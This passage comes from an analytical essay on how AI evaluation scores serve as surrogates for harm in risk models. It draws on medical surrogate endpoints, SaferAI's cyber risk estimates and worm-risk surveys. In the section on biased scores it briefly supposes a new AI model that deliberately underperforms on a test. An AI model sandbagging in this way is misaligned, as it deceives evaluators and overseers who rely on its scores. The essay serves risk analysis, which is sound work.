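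Cancer researchers face a similar problem when they pool trials of different drugs. Earlier work had suggested that a surrogate might be valid for some treatment classes but not others, so Poad, Khan and colleagues (2022) examined the classes separately in *The Validity of Surrogate Endpoints in Sub Groups of Metastatic Colorectal Cancer*.

### Why testing has to continue

Once a developer relies on the rule, it stops running A/B tests on the changes with the best scores. In the support-agent example, the developer sees outcomes only for changes that score between −3.02 and 2.94. If large gains in the score stopped helping customers, perhaps because the team had learned to write replies that the judge scores highly, almost all the evidence would be outside that range.

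Schultzberg simulated this failure. After a certain point, raising the true score by more than 2 points began to make the outcome worse. The rule kept releasing about 19 of every 150 proposed changes, and 31% of the released changes failed to help users, above the 10% limit. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests for anything unusual detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs.

His remedy is to keep testing a random share of the changes that the rule would release anyway. Auditing 40% of them detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically after three or four further rounds of 150 changes. The audits needn't delay a release, because the developer can give the new version to most users and keep a small group on the old one. But they reduce the savings the rule was meant to provide. A developer that releases few changes would have to audit most of them to detect the problem in time.

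The confirmatory trials for accelerated approvals serve a similar purpose, but the FDA requires one for every drug instead of a random sample. It does not require them for traditional approvals, even those based on a surrogate. If the relation between an accepted surrogate and survival weakens, as it did in colorectal cancer, regulators may have no routine source of data for detecting the change.

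### From product metrics to harm

Schultzberg's outcomes are all product metrics, and he offers no comparable data on harm. To draw the same graph for harm, a developer would need dozens of changes of the same kind, each with a measured effect on a safety or capability score and an estimate of its effect on harm from a randomised experiment. Bean's study and the laboratory trial would add very few points to that graph, and neither measured harm itself.

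A large developer could probably build such a collection for common harms. Suppose a chatbot contributes to some harm in 1 of every 10,000 users during a test, and a safeguard would prevent a fifth of these cases. The developer would need about 3.5 million users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the test would add only one point to the graph. A test of that size is feasible for the most popular products if the developer can find out about the harm, much of which happens after the user has closed the chat. For a harm that affects 1 user in 10 million, each group would need about 3.5 billion people.

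## Allowing for surrogate failure when estimating harm from AI

When a harm is too rare to count in an experiment, analysts have to estimate it. They describe how the harm would happen, break it into steps, and ask experts how much an AI model with a given evaluation score would help with each step. They then combine the answers into a probability or a yearly loss. Published risk models of this kind mostly assume that the score captures everything about an AI model that affects the harm. The failures of surrogate endpoints in medicine suggest adding a term to these risk models for whatever the score misses.

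### From a benchmark score to a yearly loss

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this on one step of a cyberattack, in which a criminal group has used phishing emails to get into a large company and now needs working malware. Forecasters had put the group's chance of success without a language model at 25%. The researchers showed cybersecurity experts five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that were the hardest puzzle its AI model could solve. The fastest human teams had solved the easiest of these tasks in 7 minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours.

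The experts' estimates of the group's chance of success came to 30% to 35% with the models of early 2025, and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve nearly all of Cybench. In the higher range, AI would multiply the group's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 2 to 5.6. Only seven experts answered every question, and they disagreed widely.

The same organisation, SaferAI, then built risk models of nine whole attacks, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), each risk model multiplies four factors:

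**expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success**

In an invented example, 100 groups each attempt 20 attacks a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $200,000 of damage per success, which adds up to $20 million of damage a year. If an AI model raised each of these four factors by only 20%, the damage would roughly double. The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting into the network and running malicious code, given that the previous step worked.

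For ransomware attacks on small companies, nine experts estimated the factors at several levels of performance on Cybench or BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software vulnerabilities. They gave a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values for each factor, discussed their answers, and revised them. A computer repeatedly drew values from these ranges and multiplied them to produce a range of estimated yearly damage for each level of performance.

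Making these estimates took so much of the experts' time that a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced the estimates for the other eight attacks by playing five different experts. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. For the same ransomware attack, people estimated a much larger increase in damage than the model did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

According to these estimates, the AI models of late 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios but lowered it for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to the language model's assumption that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to its ranges, which tended to be narrower than those in the original data and so lowered the averages. They advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

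Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, start from the result of an imagined uplift study instead of a benchmark score. The study finds that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, working alone for three months, to develop "elite exploits", which are attacks on widely used software that spread without anyone clicking anything and give the attacker extensive control. The scenario also assumes that anyone can download the model and that it has no safeguards.

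Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters about the damage to expect if AI reached a hypothetical level of capability. Respondents thought a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 would then be about three times as likely, and median estimates of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold. The survey had only 17 to 21 respondents per round and took place before Anthropic's Claude Mythos greatly improved on earlier models at developing exploits. The median expert expected AI to reach the level described in the survey in 2031, which Halstead and Righetti now consider conservative.

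Researchers have used the same approach in biology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts expected the risk to rise substantially if language models achieved certain evaluation results.

### What the score leaves out

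In the SaferAI risk models, the estimated damage depends on the AI model only through its benchmark score. Two AI models with the same score therefore get the same estimate, even if one is much cheaper or better at deceiving people. This assumption is a version of Prentice's condition, which requires the outcome to depend on the treatment only through the surrogate.

Phishing had the largest estimated increase in damage from the AI of late 2025, although neither benchmark tests an AI model's ability to manipulate people. The language model's justification for its estimates was that AI could write personalised emails and gather information about victims. The phishing estimate therefore seems to have relied mostly on general knowledge about AI rather than on the hacking scores.

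Someone working on these risk models, commenting on the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, called the reliance on two benchmarks "probably the main limitation". The commenter also doubted that much can be learned about Claude Mythos Preview's potential impact from its benchmark scores. The team is adding other evidence, such as tests on simulated computer networks. This should reduce how much goes unmeasured, but it can't show that everything has been measured.

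The experts' ranges may not allow for what the scores miss. An expert could widen a range because AI models with the same score differ in other ways, but the questions ask about an AI model that can solve a given task and don't ask how much such models vary. Giving that variation a separate term is safer because readers can then see how large the analyst thinks it is.

### An example with an off-pathway term

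The numbers in this example are invented. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds. An increase of 0.5, for example, multiplies the odds by about 1.65. If the yearly probability of some harm is 1%, that raises it to about 1.6%. The harm model is:

**change in log-odds of harm = slope × change in score + off-pathway term**

Suppose a new AI model scores one unit higher than the last one. The analyst's best guess for the slope is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The off-pathway term covers everything else about the new model that affects harm. It has a mean of 0, because the analyst doesn't know whether these differences increase or reduce harm, and a standard deviation of 0.6. Both uncertainties follow bell curves, and they are independent, so the standard deviation of the total is √(0.3² + 0.6²) = 0.67.

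| | Mean change in log-odds | Standard deviation | 90% range for the odds ratio | Chance that harm does not rise | Chance that the odds more than triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.0 to 2.7 | 5% | 2% |
| With the off-pathway term | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.55 to 5.0 | 23% | 19% |
| After one uplift study | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.70 to 2.2 | 28% | 0.5% |

An analyst who relies on the score alone would be almost sure that the new model increases harm but doesn't triple the odds. Adding the off-pathway term makes both conclusions doubtful. It also raises the average odds ratio from about 1.7 to 2.1, even though the term's mean is zero, because a harmful surprise adds more to the odds than an equally large beneficial one subtracts. For a rare harm, expected damage rises by nearly the same proportion.

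A more precise evaluation would hardly help. If the score change had a standard error of 0.2, the total standard deviation would be 0.68 instead of 0.67. In Schultzberg's customer-support example, halving the standard error of the evaluation from 1 point to 0.5 lowers the gain a developer needs before releasing a change without an A/B test from 2.94 points to 2.36. By the same formula, an evaluation with no error would still require a gain of 2.16 points.

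Data on the outcome help much more. Suppose an uplift study of the new AI model estimates the total change in log-odds at 0.1, with a standard error of 0.4. The analyst weights each estimate by one divided by its variance, so the earlier estimate of 0.5 gets a weight of 2.2 and the study gets 6.25. The new mean is (2.2 × 0.5 + 6.25 × 0.1) ÷ 8.45, or about 0.20, and the standard deviation falls to 0.34. An analyst who left out the off-pathway term would have lowered the mean only to 0.36, because they were too confident in the score and so gave the study too little weight.

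The analyst learns much less from the study about the next AI model. If that model scores another unit higher and has its own unrelated off-pathway term, the analyst's standard deviation for the further change is still 0.66. One study can't show whether a surprising result came from the slope, which the next model shares, or from something specific to the model tested, so researchers need studies of many models to separate the two.

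### How each kind of failure changes the estimate

The off-pathway term can have a nonzero mean. For example, if the new AI model is also cheaper, the analyst should expect more people to misuse it. Other failures affect the slope or the score. The table changes one assumption of the example at a time and keeps the off-pathway standard deviation at 0.6.

| Assumption | Mean change in log-odds | Chance that harm does not rise |
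|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.50 | 23% |
| Off-pathway harm: a lower price adds 0.3 | 0.80 | 12% |
| Slope near zero: a 30% chance that the score has no bearing on harm | 0.35 | 31% |
| Slope that changes: 0.2 below a threshold and 1.5 above it, with half of the rise above | 0.85 | 10% |
| Biased score: 0.6 of the rise comes from having seen the test questions | 0.20 | 37% |

The slope could be near zero if the score predicted harm only because both had a shared cause, such as general capability, much as HDL cholesterol predicted heart disease without causing it. A distribution for the slope with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3 doesn't represent this possibility well, because it makes values close to zero unlikely. It is better to give zero its own probability, as the table does.

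A slope that changes with the score could lead to false reassurance. Several experts in the malware pilot thought the two hardest Cybench tasks required a different level of ability, and that a model able to solve them could make attackers much more likely to succeed. Similarly, the language model that estimated attacks on large infrastructure rated the AI of late 2025 as little help with sophisticated exploits but predicted that a model that had mastered the benchmarks would manage real ones. An analyst who had measured the slope only among weaker AI models would miss this jump. Schultzberg notes that his rule has the same weakness, because it assumes that each additional point has the same effect at every score.

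A biased score overstates or understates how much the AI model's real ability rose, so the analyst has to adjust the score term. In the table, the bias makes the new model look more dangerous than it is. If the new model had instead deliberately done badly on the test, its ability might have risen by 1.5 units while its score rose by 1, and the mean change would be 0.75.

### How wide the off-pathway term should be

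The standard deviation of 0.6 has a large effect on the results, and there is no good measurement of it for AI. In medicine, researchers can estimate the equivalent from trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues describe a method by Elliott and colleagues that uses those trials to calculate the chance that a new treatment will harm patients, given its measured effect on the surrogate. If the surrogate effect is measured without error, the remaining uncertainty is:

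**width = standard deviation of effects on the outcome × √(1 − R²)**

If the effects of new AI models on the log-odds of harm had a standard deviation of 0.8, a trial-level R² of 0.44 would give a width of 0.6. An R² of 0.85, the value for disease-free survival in one type of breast cancer, would give 0.31. An R² of 0.03, the value for complete response to breast cancer drugs given before surgery, would give 0.79.

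The argument for borrowing R² from drug trials is that medicine has far more comparisons between surrogates and outcomes than any other field, and weak surrogates are common there. An analyst who leaves the term out because there are no AI data is in effect setting its width to zero. Medical experience gives little reason to believe that width, whereas a borrowed figure is at least based on real surrogates.

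But R² has no units, so an analyst also needs to know how much the effects on harm vary between AI models. Drug trials can't supply that, partly because drugs that reach large trials have passed animal studies and smaller human trials, which should remove some of the worst off-pathway harms. New AI models undergo different checks. An AI developer may also make changes comparable to altering a drug's price, number of users and dose all at once, which a drug company doesn't usually do.

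CAST gives a rough sense of scale. The heart-rhythm drugs it tested multiplied the odds of death by about 2.5, an increase of 0.92 in the log-odds. If off-pathway terms had a standard deviation of 0.6, about one intervention in 16 would do at least that much off-pathway harm. That rate seems too high for drugs in large trials, since doctors remember CAST as an extreme case, but less so for AI misuse. An AI model cheap enough to attract 80% more attackers would by itself raise the log-odds of a rare harm by about 0.6.

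It therefore seems reasonable to use drug trials as evidence that the width is not zero, but not to copy a number from them. The analyst can instead show how the answer depends on the width:

| Width of the off-pathway term | Chance that harm does not rise | Chance that the odds more than triple |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 12% | 8% |
| 0.6 | 23% | 19% |
| 1.0 | 32% | 28% |

Suppose a developer will release the AI model only if the chance of tripling the odds is below 10%. The decision changes at a width of about 0.36, so people who disagree about the width may still agree on what to do. Analysts could also get the width directly from experts by asking how much harm might differ between two AI models with the same score. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues let the risk of surrogate failure vary between groups of patients. An analyst could likewise use different widths for novices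 and professional attackers, or for a small update and an entirely new AI model.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports a suggestion from a workshop of 22 experts that many current risk models may give only a lower bound on harm because they cover only some of the ways it could happen. If so, the term for what is missing should have a mean above zero in an estimate of total harm. However, an AI model that is better at finding software flaws also helps defenders fix them, and a test of attacking ability wouldn't measure that benefit.

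A detailed risk model can also understate uncertainty because its errors are correlated. Jackson and colleagues write that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, though an AI model that is good at creating malware is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose an attack has five steps, and the analyst's estimate of AI's effect on each has a standard deviation of 0.3 on a log scale. The standard deviation of the total effect is 0.67 if the errors are independent and 1.5 if they are perfectly correlated. SaferAI reduces this problem by taking the estimates for all the factors in each simulated attack from one expert, so that one expert's high estimate for a step is not combined with another's low estimate for the next.

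Representing these relationships fully would take many more estimates, because 5 parameters form 10 pairs and 10 form 45. A single off-pathway term for the whole attack is cruder, but an analyst can widen it without estimating every pair.

As another check, Halstead and Righetti not only multiplied capability, willingness and damage but also asked respondents to estimate the total risk directly, in case their risk model had left something out. In the risk model, the extra damage from the first major worm attack was roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The direct estimates of total damage from all such attacks were tens of billions of dollars a year. These figures measure different things, but both indicate a large increase in risk. That agreement is somewhat reassuring, although the respondents had read an early version of the report before answering, so their estimates were not independent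 of it.

### When no outcome trial is possible

Outcome data would narrow the estimate, but nobody can run a trial that counts catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues explain that analysts normally validate a risk model by comparing its predictions with what happened, but these models are meant to help prevent the events needed for that comparison.

Years without a catastrophe are also very weak evidence about the size of the risk. Suppose the yearly risk is either 1% or 2%, with equal probability. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 90% in the first case and 82% in the second, so observing ten such years would raise our probability for the lower risk only from 50% to 53%. Choosing between the two figures on that basis would double or halve our estimate of the risk on almost no evidence.

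This objection means that the off-pathway term will stay wide for catastrophic harm, but the term still belongs in the estimate, because without outcome data the analyst has even less reason to assume that the score captures everything. Researchers can also test parts of the path to harm, which Jackson and colleagues call partial validation. They recommend doing this and also checking whether a risk model's conclusions hold when its uncertain inputs change. These checks can identify which of the listed inputs matter most, but not a route to harm that nobody listed.

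Uplift studies are the best available tests of many steps, but they are surrogates too. The participants in the wet-lab study, for example, were volunteers working legally, and nobody can recruit a state's best hackers for a realistic test of espionage. Murray and colleagues add that a study can test only existing AI systems. They prefer expert estimates for future systems, because experts can consider a level of ability that no AI model has reached.

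An analyst can allow for surrogate failure by giving the uplift study its own off-pathway term, which represents the gap between the study's result and real harm. The study in the earlier example had a standard error of 0.4. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.5, the combined uncertainty is √(0.4² + 0.5²) = 0.64. The study then moves the mean of the harm estimate to 0.29 instead of 0.20, and reduces its standard deviation to 0.46 instead of 0.34. Even a study with millions of participants would leave a standard deviation of 0.40.

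Incident records are closer still to the outcome because they count real damage, but they have serious gaps. Attackers tend to publicise only their successes, and companies hide breaches to protect their reputations or never notice them. Jackson and colleagues say that records often don't show which AI tools an attacker used, and that different sources report very different losses. Better detection would also look like an increase in harm, as with finasteride and prostate cancer. If companies began reporting 30% of attacks instead of 20%, the recorded number would rise by half even if the real number stayed the same.

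Attacks carried out without AI will also become harder to find for comparison, because criminals increasingly use AI for ordinary tasks and investigators may have no way to tell. Jackson and colleagues conclude that recruiting people for uplift studies may eventually be the only way to estimate what attackers could do without AI.

Some historical events are closer to experiments, because a powerful capability suddenly becomes available to many more people. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published advanced exploits developed by the US National Security Agency. Within two months, attackers had used them in the WannaCry and NotPetya worms, which Halstead and Righetti estimate caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively. This damage is better evidence about the effect of spreading such a capability than any benchmark can provide.

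But this is only one leak, and the damage depended on much besides the exploits. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch that stopped it after seven hours. NotPetya's creators designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine, although it spread far beyond. Halstead and Righetti think that worse versions of either worm could have caused around $100 billion of damage. The same capability could therefore lead to losses that differ by a factor of 100.

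### Attackers and defenders who adapt

Even a good estimate of harm from AI can become outdated because people respond to new AI models. Bacteria and tumours can evolve resistance to a drug, but attackers can deliberately change their methods. Murray and colleagues give the example of the Cl0p ransomware group, which was known for both encrypting and stealing victims' files but now increasingly just steals them. An estimate of how much AI helps with encryption would be less relevant to that group's attacks than it once was.

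Defenders adapt too, by repairing software, watching their networks more closely or using AI themselves. The SaferAI risk models leave out these responses because, Murray and colleagues say, attackers probably adopt AI faster than defenders. The expert survey in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) partly supports this reasoning, since the experts expected AI to benefit attackers more but also expected the gap to narrow. A risk model that leaves out defenders' responses may therefore be roughly right soon after an AI system's release but overestimate the harm later.

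Developers can try to give defenders a head start. Halstead and Righetti asked respondents about letting vetted defenders use an unrestricted AI model for four months before anyone could download it. The median respondents thought this would reduce the risk of damaging worms, but several doubted that four months was long enough. The same model, with the same score, could therefore cause more or less harm depending on who received it first.

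An analyst can allow for adaptation by widening the off-pathway term over time. In the earlier example, the uplift study reduced the standard deviation from 0.67 to 0.34. Suppose that changes in attackers' and defenders' behaviour add an independent, unpredictable shift with a standard deviation of 0.3 every six months. After two years, the total standard deviation is √(0.34² + 4 × 0.3²) = 0.69, slightly more than before the study.

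Analysts could also try to simulate the contest between attackers and defenders. Jackson and colleagues consider this feasible, but it would add many parameters that nobody knows how to estimate well. Analysts could instead keep the risk models simple and redo them often, using new uplift studies and incident data. Workshop participants doubted that the people who build risk models and evaluations have the resources to keep up.
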